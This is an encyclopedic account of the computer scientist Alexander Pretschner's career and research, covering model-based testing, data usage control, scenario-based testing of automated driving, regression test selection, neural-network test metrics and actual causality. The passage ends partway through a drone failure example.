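# Alexander Pretschner: career and research in software engineering

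## Studies, doctorate and early work on software testing, to 2005

Alexander Pretschner is a German computer scientist who works on software testing, information security and accountability. A system is accountable if people can investigate an unwanted event, find what caused it and assign responsibility for it. Pretschner has been a full professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since 2012. As of December 2026, he is also a scientific director of fortiss, Bavaria's research institute for software-intensive systems, and a member of the board of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), a board he chaired until 1 April 2026.

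Pretschner studied computer science at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in western Germany, and received his diploma in 1998. He then went to the University of Kansas on a Fulbright scholarship for a master's degree. His research group's page, TUM's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Pretschner*, dates the scholarship to 1998, and TUM's professor profile of the same title dates it to 1999, so both probably refer to the 1998–99 academic year.

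In Kansas he worked as a research assistant for Susan Gauch, who chaired his thesis committee, and his subject was web search. Pretschner, in *Ontology Based Personalized Search*, his master's thesis, started from the complaint that search engines treated all users alike, and that only about half of the top twenty results were relevant to the person searching. His remedy was a profile of each user's interests, which a program built from the pages the user had visited without asking the user anything. The skeleton of the profile was Magellan, a public web directory with about 4,400 subjects arranged as a tree. For each subject the program merged ten sample pages into one long text and turned that text into a list of word weights. The weight of word $i$ in text $j$ was

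$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{tf}_{ij} \cdot \log\frac{N}{n_i}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{ij}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ the number of texts in the collection and $n_i$ the number of texts that contain the word. A word that is frequent in one text and rare elsewhere therefore counts most. The program treated each visited page in the same way and looked for the subjects whose weights were most similar, measured by the angle between the two lists taken as vectors. How much a visit added to the user's interest in a subject depended on the time spent on the page and on the page's length. Search results that matched strong interests then moved up the list.

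The profiles became stable over time and matched the users' real interests quite well. The improvement in the search results was noticeable but, as Pretschner wrote, small. He and Gauch presented the work as *Ontology based personalized search* (1999) at an IEEE conference on artificial intelligence tools in Chicago in November 1999. Gauch, Chaffee and Pretschner later published a journal article, *Ontology-based personalized search and browsing* (2003). By then Pretschner was in Munich, working on a different subject.

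Pretschner's 234-page TUM dissertation, *Zum modellbasierten funktionalen Test reaktiver Systeme* ("On the model-based functional testing of reactive systems", 2003), dealt with testing systems that keep responding to inputs from their surroundings, such as a controller in a car. The German National Library files it under smart cards and constraint logic programming, among other headings. His advisor was Manfred Broy, a professor of computer science at TUM, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alexander Pretschner*. TUM and the computer science bibliography dblp's *Alexander Pretschner* both place the degree in Munich, and he went to Zurich only afterwards. Some online profiles wrongly credit him with a doctorate from ETH Zurich or from Stanford.

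### Testing against a model

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. This requires a specification, which states what the system is supposed to do. For example, someone who asks a car's internal network for the CD player's address and gets a number back cannot tell whether the number is right without a specification. Pretschner and Philipps (2002) argued in *Szenarien modellbasierten Testens* ("Scenarios of model-based testing") that all testing needs redundancy, because a single description of a system's behaviour leaves nothing to compare it with. Jan Philipps, a colleague at TUM, co-wrote much of Pretschner's early work.

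In software testing, the oracle is the person or program that judges the outputs. It has to be a person if the specification is a prose document or an idea in a customer's head, but it can be a program if the specification is precise enough for a computer to execute. Even then, no program can decide in general whether two systems behave alike on every input. Pretschner and Philipps therefore counted a system as conforming when it agrees with its specification on a given set of inputs and expected outputs. They admitted that this definition was unsatisfying, and it still leaves the difficulty of choosing the set.

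Model-based testing is one way of choosing tests. Engineers write a model of the intended behaviour, often an executable state machine, and check that it matches what the customer wants. They then write test case specifications, which describe the kind of test they want without spelling out each one. A specification can be functional (a device drops out of the network and comes back), structural (every branch of the model runs at least once) or stochastic (inputs follow some probability distribution). A generator searches the model for runs that fit the specification. Each run, or trace, contains a series of inputs and the outputs that the model produced, so it can serve as a test as it stands. The tester feeds the inputs to the system under test and checks whether it produces the same outputs.

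The model has to be simpler than the system. Pretschner, Prenninger and colleagues (2005) point out in *One Evaluation of Model-Based Testing and its Automation* that checking a model that contained every detail would take as much effort as checking the system itself. However, tests from a simpler model cannot reach anything the model leaves out. Somebody also has to write driver software that turns the model's abstract inputs into real ones and simplifies the system's real outputs so that they can be compared with the model's.

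The origin of the model also matters. If engineers generate the code from the model, or extract the model from finished code, comparing the two amounts to testing the code against itself, and a person has to judge the outputs. Pretschner and Philipps still saw some use in such tests, such as catching faults in the code generator or wrong assumptions about the hardware. To get automatic verdicts, engineers have to build the model and the system separately, which is expensive, and when the two disagree, someone must still find out which is wrong. The central question for Pretschner and Philipps was therefore whether building a model and generating tests from it takes less effort than writing the tests directly. They thought only empirical studies could answer it.

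By then, Pretschner had some industrial experience with the technique from work on smart cards. In *Model based testing for real*, Pretschner, Slotosch and colleagues (2004) described that work as a feasibility study and considered the question of what to test unsolved. In January 2004 he co-organised a seminar on model-based testing at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. The seminar led to a volume of lectures, *Model-Based Testing of Reactive Systems* (Broy, Jonsson and colleagues, 2005), which Pretschner edited with four others. The book covers topics from the theory of finite state machines to tools and standard notations for tests. Pretschner wrote the chapter on method with Philipps and the glossary with Martin Leucker. Wolfgang Prenninger, another Munich colleague, wrote a chapter of case studies with two co-authors.

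### The BMW study

With Prenninger, Stefan Wagner and others at TUM and BMW, Pretschner studied whether generated tests work better than tests engineers write by hand. They knew of no earlier study that had systematically compared the two. They presented the results in May 2005 at the International Conference on Software Engineering in St. Louis, when Pretschner was already at ETH Zurich.

The team tested a software simulation of the NetworkMaster, a controller in MOST, which is a ring-shaped network that connects a car's CD changer, navigation system and other infotainment devices. The NetworkMaster keeps a registry of the available functions and their addresses, and answers queries from devices that need to locate one another. Suppliers build the actual controllers, but the carmaker needs a simulation to try out the controller together with other devices. An outside firm had written the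 simulation, which was still in beta. The part that corresponded to the team's model was about 12,300 lines of C.

They built the model in AutoFocus, a tool in which components exchange messages in step with a common clock and each basic component is a state machine. The model had 17 components and 104 transitions between states. It left out the periodic check that all devices are still alive and grouped error codes that the controller treats alike. Instead of physical time, it had one event for starting a timer and another for the timer's expiry. When a test ran against the simulation, the driver software replaced the expiry event with a wait of the right length. Programmable nodes stood in for the CD changer and the other devices. At the end of each test, the driver downloaded the simulation's registry and compared it with the model's.

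While building the model, before any tests were run, the team found 3 major inconsistencies, 7 omissions and 20 ambiguities in the requirements, which existed as informal diagrams of message exchanges. They corrected these documents and gave them to the developers of the simulation, to test engineers who worked without the model, and to other engineers who worked with it. The corrected documents did not include the model, so misunderstandings could still get into the code.

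To generate tests, the team started with seven plain questions, such as how the controller reacts when devices do not answer, and refined them into 33 test case specifications. They translated these and the model into a constraint logic program, in which the programmer states conditions and the computer searches for values that meet them. The search worked with whole sets of values at a time and skipped any set of states that an earlier one already covered. The generator chose at random where the conditions left a choice.

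The team compared seven kinds of test suite and a combination of two of them. For the three hand-made suites in the last rows of the table, they reported only that the result was roughly the same as for the random tests from the model.

| How the tests came about | Tests | Distinct errors found |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, using the model | 105 | 18 |
| By hand, using the model, plus the clarified requirements scenarios | 148 | 20 |
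| Generated from the model, with test case specifications | 990 | 23 |
| Generated at random from the model | 600 | 15 |
| Random inputs, without the model | 450 | 8 |
| By hand, from the original requirements scenarios | 43 | roughly 15 |
| By hand, from the clarified requirements scenarios | 50 | roughly 15 |
| By hand, with traditional techniques | 61 | roughly 15 |

Together, the test suites exposed 26 errors. Thirteen were programming errors, and eleven were requirements errors, meaning that fixing them required changing the requirements documents. This distinction determines whether the carmaker or the supplier has to act. The other two errors were in the model, whose builders had worked from mistaken requirements. Domain experts rated 15 of the 24 errors in the simulation as severe because they would have kept the whole system from working properly afterwards.

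Model-based tests found two to six times as many requirements errors as tests that engineers had designed without the model, but about as many programming errors. Pretschner and colleagues attribute the difference to the thorough review of the requirements that building the model had forced, because the results of that review went straight into the model. The team also used the model to generate the expected outputs for the tests designed without it, so the study compares only ways of choosing inputs. A tester with no model would also have had to work out the expected outputs from the documents, and might well have done worse.

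Automation did less well than one might expect. Each batch of generated tests, 165 or 330 of them, found about 20 errors, the same as the 148 hand-made tests. All five batches together found 23. The paper's abstract gives this as an 11% increase in detected errors for a sixfold increase in tests. But the increase from 20 to 23 is 15%, and the 11% appears to be three errors out of the total of 26. The 105 hand-made tests had missed two errors only because the tester forgot two cases, so 107 tests would have been enough to find 20, and one could put the ratio of tests at nine to one.

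The generated tests found five errors that the 148 hand-made tests missed, and missed two that the hand-made tests found, a net gain of three. The five occurred in situations so odd that the team doubted a human tester would have thought of them, and the domain experts considered these situations unlikely. Together the two sets found 25 of the 26 errors, so there is a good case for using both.

The 600 purely random tests from the model found 15 errors, fewer than a single batch of 165 tests generated with the help of test case specifications. People who understood the controller wrote those specifications, which is one reason the team warned against taking the word "automation" too literally.

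They also measured coverage, here the share of a program's conditions and decisions that evaluated to both true and false during the tests. Coverage of the model correlated quite closely with the number of errors found (0.84, with one axis on a logarithmic scale), and coverage of the C code less closely (0.68). At high levels, however, more coverage did not necessarily reveal more errors. The random inputs chosen without the model covered a comparatively large part of the code but found few errors. Pretschner and colleagues concluded that the measure called for some scepticism, and they were wary of using it to generate tests.

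The exact numbers warrant caution because the study covered one controller, one modelling language and one unfinished implementation. Different people had designed the hand-made suites, with different knowledge of the system, so some of the difference between suites may be due to the testers. The team had sorted the observed failures into 26 classes by hand, assuming that each class had a single cause, but could not check this because the code came from an outside firm. They thought the findings might hold for similar embedded devices but could not say whether they hold for business software. Automation might compare more favourably there, because each test of the controller took at least ten seconds, which limited how many the team could run, and a system without that restriction might allow far more.

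Pretschner and colleagues also did not assess the cost of model-based testing, although Pretschner and Philipps had asked in 2002 about the effort involved. Some of that effort is still clear from the study. The generator needed manual tuning, and someone had to inspect every test run in which the simulation and the model differed, which becomes tedious when a hundred tests expose the same error. A year later, Pretschner returned to the subject in a paper of his own, which dblp lists as "Zur Kosteneffektivität des modellbasierten Testens" (On the cost-effectiveness of model-based testing).

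## Zurich, Kaiserslautern and Karlsruhe: controlling data after its release

After his doctorate, Pretschner became a senior researcher at ETH Zurich. He stayed five years, according to his TUM profile, which gives no dates. He was there by May 2005, and his group's TUM page lists courses he taught in Zurich from autumn 2005 to spring 2008, so he probably started in late 2003 or in 2004. He taught security engineering, first with Heiko Mantel and then with David Basin, who became a regular co-author. In 2007 he also held visiting posts at the University of Trento, the University of Innsbruck and Télécom Bretagne in Rennes.

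In 2008 he moved to Kaiserslautern to manage a group at Fraunhofer IESE, an institute for applied research in software engineering. Attract, a Fraunhofer funding programme, paid for the group. He was also an adjunct associate professor at TU Kaiserslautern, where he taught from winter 2008/09 to summer 2010. TUM dates the Attract grant from 2008 to 2013, though he left before it ended.

He then became a full professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where he taught from the winter of 2010/11 to the winter of 2011/12. A KIT press release (2010) introduced him as head of a group called "Certifiable Trustworthy Informatics Systems", with funding from the EU, the German Research Foundation and Google. He began teaching at TUM in the summer semester of 2012. Florian Kelbert, one of his doctoral students, moved from KIT to TUM that June, according to Kelbert's staff page at Imperial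 College London.

The Attract project was titled "Distributed Data Usage Control", and usage control was Pretschner's main subject in all three cities. He received a Google Focused Research Award in 2011 and IBM Faculty Awards in 2012 and 2013. TUM's professor profile also lists the Google award for 2012, but his own page does not.

### Rules for data in other people's hands

Access control determines who may obtain data, and usage control extends it to what the recipient does with the data afterwards. In *Distributed Usage Control* (2006), Pretschner, Hilty and Basin call the party that hands over data the provider and the party that receives it the consumer. One party can be both, such as a mobile network operator that receives a phone's location and passes it to a company offering a location-based service. If the phone's owner wants the company to delete the location after use, the operator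 has to pass on that condition too.

A usage control policy is a set of such conditions. Some concern the past or present, such as whether the data's owner has consented, and ordinary access control can check them before releasing the data. Others, called obligations, concern the future. For example, the consumer may have to delete the data within thirty days, make no more than three copies, use it for only one purpose or notify the owner of every use.

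Obligations are hard to enforce because the provider cannot see inside the consumer's computer and learns about it only from the messages it sends. Pretschner and colleagues therefore asked what a provider can achieve with the available technology. It can control some obligations by releasing the data only to software that will not break them, as sellers of films and music do with digital rights management (DRM). Otherwise, it may be able to observe violations through audits, tamper-proof logs or watermarks that identify the source of an illegal copy, and respond with a penalty, a lower trust rating or legal action. The researchers compare this to traffic lights, where the police cannot stop drivers from going through a red light but can use cameras to fine those who do. If the provider can neither control nor observe an obligation, it has to trust the consumer.

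A provider can hardly verify that a consumer has deleted data, but it may be able to verify that the consumer's computer executed the delete command. Pretschner and colleagues allow the provider to substitute a weaker rule that requires only executing the command, as long as anyone who violates it has also violated the original rule. A consumer who complied with the original rule is then safe from accusation, but one who ran the command and kept a copy goes unnoticed. The researchers expected the first applications in places such as banks, supermarket chains and public administrations, where computers are easier to control and people are more likely to break rules by accident than on purpose.

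Pretschner and his co-authors later added a rule for data that is passed on several times. Anyone who passes it on may only reduce the rights attached to it and increase the duties. Otherwise, a consumer could send the data to himself on easier terms.

### A language for obligations

A computer can check an obligation only if it is written precisely. Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues (2007) proposed the Obligation Specification Language (OSL) for this purpose in *A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control*. Their co-authors were Basin and two researchers from DoCoMo Euro-Labs, a mobile communications laboratory in Munich, Christian Schaefer and Thomas Walter. The team had first interviewed public administrations, data protection officers, health care providers, military organisations and companies about the rules they needed.

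OSL builds on temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, here a log that lists the events at each step of time. With one step per day, "delete document $D$ within thirty days" becomes

$$\mathrm{within}\bigl(30,\; E_{\mathrm{fst}}(\mathit{delete}, \{(\mathit{object}, D)\})\bigr)$$

The inner part, $E_{\mathrm{fst}}(\ldots)$, is true on any day on which a deletion of $D$ starts. If the consumer receives $D$ and accepts the rule on day $n$, the whole formula is true when a deletion starts on at least one of the days $n, n+1, \ldots, n+29$. The day of receipt counts as the first of the thirty. Take two consumers who both receive $D$ on day 0:

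| Day | Log of consumer A | Log of consumer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | receives $D$ | receives $D$ |
| 4 | prints $D$ | prints $D$ |
| 21 | deletes $D$ | |
| 33 | | deletes $D$ |

Consumer A meets the obligation on day 21, and nothing that happens later can change that. Consumer B's outcome is undecided until the end of day 29. B has then gone thirty days without a deletion and has broken the rule, so the deletion on day 33 comes too late. A monitoring program can determine both outcomes without storing the log, because it only has to count down from thirty and check for the deletion.

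The deadline matters because a monitor could never tell from a log, however long, that the consumer had broken a rule to delete the data "eventually". Hilty and colleagues found no such rule in their study, as people always set a time limit.

Other operators count events or add up time. With them, a policy can allow a consumer to play a film at most three times until he has paid ten dollars, or to watch a stream for no more than five hours in total. UCON, an earlier and well-known model of usage control, describes how a mechanism makes decisions before and during an access. According to the OSL paper, UCON cannot express the thirty-day rule, because the data must be deleted whether or not anyone uses it.

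The team also wrote programs that translate between OSL and parts of two languages for DRM licences, so that existing DRM products could enforce OSL policies. Every licence in the chosen part of ODRL, one of the two languages, has an equivalent in OSL, but some OSL policies have no equivalent in that part of ODRL. The translator also recognises only certain ways of writing a rule and misses others with the same meaning. OSL treats "play" or "copy" as a bare name, so somebody still has to decide which operations of a real device count as copying. Hilty and colleagues left this harder problem to future work.

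### Blocking, adding and changing actions

Obligations written as a formula still have to be enforced, and *Mechanisms for Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, 2008) describes software on the consumer's computer that can do this. The model separates attempted events from actual ones. When a user tries to play a song, the mechanisms check the attempt first, and the song plays only if they allow it. Each mechanism has a condition about past events, because future events are not yet known.

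An inhibitor blocks an attempted action, such as playing a song the user has not paid for in the last month. A modifier replaces the attempted action with another, such as playing the unpaid song in poor quality. A delayer holds an action back until something else has happened. An executor adds an action of its own. The paper's example is an "Eraser", which deletes an object a set number of days after the user stored it, unless the user has already deleted it. To meet the deadline in the example above, the provider would set it to 29 days. Inhibitors and executors would be enough in principle, but the other mechanisms make the system more pleasant to use.

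Suppose a user may play a film three times, has played it twice, and now starts it on two devices at the same moment. Blocking both attempts would deny the user a showing they are entitled to, and allowing both would break the rule. The model allows one attempt but doesn't specify which. Mechanisms can also interfere with one another, for example when one triggers a second that triggers the first again, and the authors simply ruled out such combinations. They also concede that software on the computer cannot control everything around it, since a user can always photograph the screen.

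In Kaiserslautern, Pretschner continued this line of work with Judith Rüesch, Schaefer and Walter. Their paper *Formal Analyses of Usage Control Policies* presents tools that check whether a policy contradicts itself and whether a given mechanism can enforce it.

### Following the copies

If $D$ is a file, a consumer can copy it under another name, delete the original on time and still satisfy the deletion formula. But the provider wants the content to disappear in whatever form it exists. A picture from the internet may exist at the same time as network packets, an object in the browser, pixels in a window and a file in the browser's cache.

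*Representation-Independent Data Usage Control* (Pretschner, Lovat and Büchler, 2011), written at KIT, distinguishes data from the containers that hold it, such as files, windows and areas of memory. A tracking program keeps a table of which container holds which data and updates it after every relevant event. If someone copies a file, the table records that the new file holds the same data as the old one. A policy can then refer to the data, and the monitor looks up all the containers the policy applies to. Data counts as deleted when no container holds it any longer.

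The group put monitors into several layers of the system, including the operating system, the window manager and the browser. Monitoring only the processor and memory would be enough in principle, but it is very hard to tell from individual machine instructions that a user is taking a screenshot. In the group's example, members of a social network can look at a picture but cannot copy the cached file or take a screenshot of the window. Connecting the layers was easy in the model but difficult in practice, because the operating system has no information about which window shows the content of which file. The 2011 prototype solved this only for that particular case. Enrico Lovat's 2015 dissertation addressed tracking across layers more generally.

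Writing the policies was a separate problem. A rule such as "do not send non-anonymised data without notifying an administrator" does not specify whether the computer should block the message, anonymise the data or send the notification itself. Prachi Kumari worked on deriving technical rules from human ones like this, which was the subject of her TUM dissertation, *Model-Based Policy Derivation for Usage Control* (Kumari, 2015).

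### A test on Windows

*Data Loss Prevention based on data-driven Usage Control* (Wüchner and Pretschner, 2012) presents UC4Win, the most fully evaluated of the single-computer prototypes described here. UC4Win is meant to stop employees from leaking confidential data by accident. In the paper's example, bank clerks must not print customer records on shared printers, where visitors might pick them up.

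Programs on Windows open files, draw windows and print by calling functions of the operating system. UC4Win reroutes these calls inside the running program, so nobody has to change the program. Suppose a clerk opens the customer file in a text editor. UC4Win records that the editor's memory now holds customer data. When the clerk prints, UC4Win holds up the call, compares it with the policies, checks what data the editor contains, then blocks the call and displays a warning. If the clerk copies the text into a second editor through the clipboard and prints from there, UC4Win blocks that as well because it has tracked the data. Products that search for sensitive text by pattern can miss it once someone compresses or encrypts it.

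Wüchner and Pretschner measured how much this slows a computer down. One test was a script that opened a file, added some characters and saved it, as a user might. The other did almost nothing but open files, in batches of a thousand calls. They ran each test 100 times on a Windows 7 virtual machine and averaged the results. The table gives the running time relative to a computer without UC4Win.

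| Test | Without UC4Win | UC4Win, no policies | UC4Win with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing script | 100% | 117.32% | 122.12% |
| Stress test | 100% | 525.97% | 579.05% |

Ordinary editing took about 22% longer, and the stress test nearly six times as long. Most of the slowdown comes from intercepting the calls, since adding policies makes little difference. The paper describes the delay in normal use as barely noticeable, which is plausible for a short script, though no users were asked.

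Wüchner and Pretschner did not measure how many leaks UC4Win stops or how often it blocks harmless work. It could block harmless work considerably often, because it cannot track which part of a program's memory ends up in a file and so treats the file as if it contained all of it. Over time, it treats more and more harmless files as confidential. It also relies on someone else to identify the sensitive data, and it is designed for careless employees without administrator rights. Wüchner and Pretschner say that it may not withstand hackers. Ten years later the paper was runner-up for the test-of-time award at ISSRE, the software reliability conference where they had presented it.

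### Several computers at once

Some rules apply across more than one computer. *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* (Kelbert and Pretschner, 2014) gives the example of a finance department where only one person at a time may edit a document, and nobody may edit it after the chief financial officer archives it. A central server could enforce these rules, but every computer would have to report every action and wait for an answer, which would be inconvenient for someone working on a train.

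They gave each computer its own decision-making component and worked out when these components need to communicate. While the document is still open for editing, a computer has to check whether anyone else is working on it. Once the officer has archived it, the answer will always be no, and each computer can refuse on its own. Kelbert's dissertation, *Data Usage Control for Distributed Systems* (2016), turned this into what he describes as the first fully decentralised infrastructure for preventing violations. Tracking data between computers and sending the policies along added negligible overhead. The weak point from 2006 remained, because the monitor still runs on a computer that belongs to the consumer, who may tamper with it.

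Fraunhofer IESE meanwhile developed the idea into a technology called IND²UCE, which attaches small packets of usage rules to data. According to Fraunhofer, it had several prototypes, and an industrial partner planned to build it into its own software. EARTO, the European association of research and technology organisations, recognised IND²UCE in its 2014 innovation prize. EARTO's press release lists it as "highly commended" behind the winner, a search engine for biopsy images (EARTO, 2014), while its page on the ceremony lists it as third prize (EARTO, 2014). Pretschner lists the award as a prize to the institute for joint work.

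### From prevention to detection

Most of these prototypes could prevent violations, but prevention caused practical problems. Many programs do not expect the operating system to refuse a request. In TUM's *Overview* of the research, the group reports that a program was likely to crash when a monitor blocked its action by returning an error code. Users also disliked being blocked, and people tend to find ways around security mechanisms they dislike. The group therefore turned to detection, in which the system allows the action and records the violation so that someone can deal with it afterwards.

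The technical step was small because the same monitors can do either job. TUM says the problem showed up quickly, but the change of direction took years. Wüchner and Pretschner still stressed prevention in 2012, as did Kelbert in 2016. The group gives no crash rates, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from its way of blocking calls and how much would affect any preventive system.

The drawback of detection is that a fine does not bring leaked data back. Detection works better in a workplace, where the employer knows who the users are and can hold them to account, than on the open internet. It also needs a reliable record of who did what and a way to trace causes, which led the group to research accountability. In his 2016 dissertation, Wüchner also used the data flows that the Windows monitor recorded to recognise malware.

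## The chair at TU Munich since 2012

In Germany, a chair (Lehrstuhl) is a full professorship together with the research group the professor leads. Pretschner's chair was once Chair XXII, for software engineering, according to *Prof PRETSCHNER Alexander*, a profile from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, which he visited in 2018. He now leads Informatik 4, the chair of Software and Systems Engineering. On his page, TUM adds "komm." to his name in the chair's title, short for *kommissarisch*, which normally means that someone is acting head. TUM does not explain the abbreviation there, and the university library lists the same chair under his name without it.

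He has taught introductory programming, requirements engineering, systems engineering and security, and he taught a course on advanced software testing every year from 2012 to 2023. In 2015 he was a visitor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined the board of the Center for Digital Technology and Management, a joint institute of Munich's two large universities. He is now one of the center's scientific directors. He directed the Marktoberdorf summer schools on software engineering, a NATO series, in 2014, 2016 and 2018. He is an associate editor of five journals, including *Software Testing, Verification and Reliability*, where he has held the role since 2011.

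### Testing automated driving

The BMW study of 2005 compared tests by the number of errors they found, but testers have to choose their tests before they know that number. TUM's *Research* page therefore addresses the question of when a test case is "good", and the answer depends on the kind of system.

Florian Hauer worked on automated driving, the subject of his dissertation, *On Scenario-Based Testing of Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, 2021). In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a kind of traffic situation, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, and leave the speeds and distances open. Even a few open quantities allow far more combinations than anyone can simulate, and most are uninteresting, but a search program can look for the interesting ones. It simulates some combinations, gives each a fitness score, and then tries new combinations that resemble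 the best.

The score could be the smallest gap between the two cars during the run, with a smaller gap counting as better. But if the other car cuts in so late that nobody could have braked in time, testers learn nothing about the software from the crash. The score therefore has to favour situations that are dangerous but manageable. Hauer, Pretschner and Bernd Holzmüller published a paper on such fitness functions in 2019.

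A good test for one car may be useless for another. Suppose the search finds a situation in which a controller that brakes late only just avoids a collision. A controller that brakes early but steers badly might pass that test easily and fail at another speed. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller called their 2020 paper *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, according to dblp. If they are right, a fixed catalogue of tests for all cars would give false confidence, and engineers would have to search again for each system.

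Testers also need to know whether they have overlooked an entire type of situation. Hauer and Holzmüller (2019) addressed a related problem in their talk *How Many Test Scenarios Do We Need*. Recordings of real traffic help, but they easily miss rare situations. A situation that makes up a thousandth of all traffic episodes has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand episodes, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$.

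### Choosing which tests to rerun

Any change to a program can break something that worked before, so developers rerun old tests, called regression tests. IVU Traffic Technologies, a Berlin company that makes software for public transport, has more than 25,000 of them for 13.5 million lines of code. Running them all takes up to three hours, even with many in parallel. For this purpose, a test is good if the latest change could alter its result.

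Daniel Elsner wrote his dissertation on this problem, *Integrating System and Process Characteristics into Regression Test Optimization* (Elsner, 2023). *BinaryRTS* (Elsner, Kacianka et al., 2023) describes a tool for choosing the tests, which he developed with Pretschner and others at TUM and IVU. IVU already had a tool that recorded which files each Java test opened and reran the test when one of them changed. That was too crude for tests that use C++ code, because a compiler combines many C++ source files into one large library, and changing a single line meant rerunning every test that used the library.

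BinaryRTS records which individual functions (the small named pieces that make up a program) each test executes and which other files it opens, such as configuration files. IVU collects these records at night or on weekends, when it runs all the tests. When a developer submits a change, the tool compares the old code with the new and selects the tests that used anything that differs. A new function does not appear in the records, but it may replace an existing function with the same name, so BinaryRTS also selects the tests that used the existing one.

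Elsner and colleagues tried the tool for four weeks on 385 proposed changes to two versions of IVU's software, an older release that received mainly fixes and a recent one that was still gaining features. The table shows averages for the C++ tests, as a share of the values for running all of them.

| | Older release | Recent release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests selected by IVU's existing C++ method | 51% | 63% |
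| Tests selected by BinaryRTS | 26% | 37% |
| Running time with the existing method | 58% | 70% |
| Running time with BinaryRTS | 32% | 44% |

The results for individual changes varied widely around these averages. In half of the runs on the older release, BinaryRTS selected at most 0.5% of the tests, so a minority of changes to widely used code must account for most of the testing. It saved less on Java tests that call C++ code. In about half of the runs on the recent release, it selected almost as many of these tests as the older tool, probably because they all use much the same C++ code during setup.

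Skipping tests is only worthwhile if it does not let errors through. The team examined by hand the 179 runs in which BinaryRTS would have skipped failing tests, and found that the change being tested had not introduced any of the errors. Most of the failures had existed before the change or came from problems such as a faulty database connection. Others came from flaky tests, which pass or fail at random.

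This is a good result, although four weeks may be too short to reveal rare misses. The team also tried a less cautious setting, which ignored complications such as new functions with old names. It selected only 21% and 30% of the tests and also missed nothing, so the trial does not show whether the extra caution is necessary. Recording makes the tests two to three times slower, and BinaryRTS could miss an error if the records are out of date. IVU nevertheless began introducing it for all its releases.

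### Judging test data for neural networks

IVU's tests come with expected results. It is much harder to say in general what a neural network that recognises traffic signs should do, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a stop sign, which is one reason for training a network. TUM's *Project Description* for the accountability research states that for digital systems more broadly it is "inherently impractical to specify all legal interactions". The problem is especially severe for learned systems. People can label individual pictures to give the tester an expected answer for each, but the labels do not show whether the pictures cover what the network will encounter on the road.

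Mutation testing is one way to judge a set of test pictures. Engineers train deliberately faulty versions of the network, called mutants, for example by giving some training pictures the wrong labels. They then count how often a mutant's answer differs from the original network's. For a test set $T$, an original network $m$ and a mutant $m'$, the mutation score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{|\{t \in T : m(t) \neq m'(t)\}|}{|T|}$$

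A high score means that the pictures are good at exposing the fault, but training all the mutants takes a lot of computing time.

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, a paper Pretschner co-wrote, propose a cheaper measure, LSCD. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers before giving its answer. One can treat this list as a point in space, where pictures of the same kind of sign should lie close together. For each class $i$, such as stop signs, LSCD takes the centre $c_i$ of the training pictures and measures how far the test pictures $S_i$ lie from it on average:

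$$\mathrm{LSCD}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{s \in S_i} \lVert s - c_i \rVert$$

The overall LSCD is the average over all classes. A value close to that of the training pictures means that the test pictures are mostly similar to those used in training. A higher value means that the test includes unusual pictures, which reveal more about how the network will perform in new situations.

The team used three well-known image collections: handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs. They added fog, blur and similar effects to pictures that the networks had recognised, and kept the versions that the networks got wrong. This produced between 41,000 and 43,000 difficult pictures per collection, 99.56% of which passed an automatic check for realism. For the traffic signs, LSCD rose from 56 on the ordinary test pictures to about 188 on the difficult ones.

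They then trained 129 mutants with 15 kinds of fault and calculated how closely different measures correlated with the mutation score. Surprise coverage, an older measure, also uses distances between pictures but compares each one with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Accuracy, the share of pictures the network gets right, correlates negatively with the mutation score because the network makes more mistakes on test sets with a higher score.

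| Correlation with the mutation score | Digits | House numbers | Traffic signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.975 | 0.874 |
| Surprise coverage | 0.574 | 0.020 | 0.159 | 0.251 |
| Accuracy | −0.942 | −0.929 | −0.992 | −0.954 |

LSCD did far better than surprise coverage and was about 36 times as fast, taking less than three minutes for all the mutants. Vekariya and colleagues recommend it as a substitute for mutation testing that needs less computation. But in their results, accuracy correlated more strongly with the mutation score than LSCD did in all three collections, and testers measure accuracy anyway. The choice of pictures may also have raised the correlations. The team selected the difficult pictures because the networks got them wrong, so any measure that separates them from the ordinary ones may do well.

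One reason to still use LSCD alongside accuracy is that high accuracy can mean either a good network or an easy test, and a low LSCD suggests an easy test. It is unclear how far this holds beyond the two network designs and three collections in the study.

### Finding the cause of a failure

No set of tests covers everything, so some failures will occur in use. Pretschner's group therefore also uses monitors that detect unwanted events while a system is running, an approach it had developed for usage control. After an event is detected, someone has to find the cause and decide who or what was responsible.

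People often call one event the cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test fails when there are two possible causes, because removing either one leaves the other. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causality" that deals with such cases. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

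1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. If the event had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No part of the event is enough to meet the first two conditions.

Amjad Ibrahim developed tools for applying the definition in his dissertation, *An Actual Causality Framework for Accountable Systems* (Ibrahim, 2021), which Halpern and Pretschner examined. *Actual Causality Canvas* (Ibrahim, Klesel et al., 2020) describes a program in which users draw a model of possible causes and ask questions about it. One of the paper's cases comes from the flight log of a drone that lost altitude after two software modules failed: the path planning module, which chooses the route, and the path tracking module, which keeps the drone on it.

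A simplified model of the case needs five variables, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). $T$ means that tracking failed and $P$ that planning failed. $A$ means that the tracking failure brought the drone down, $B$ that the planning failure did, and $C$ that the drone came down. They are related as follows:

$$A = T, \qquad B = P \wedge \neg A, \qquad C = A \vee B$$

The middle equation means that the planning failure can bring the drone down only if the tracking failure has not already done so.

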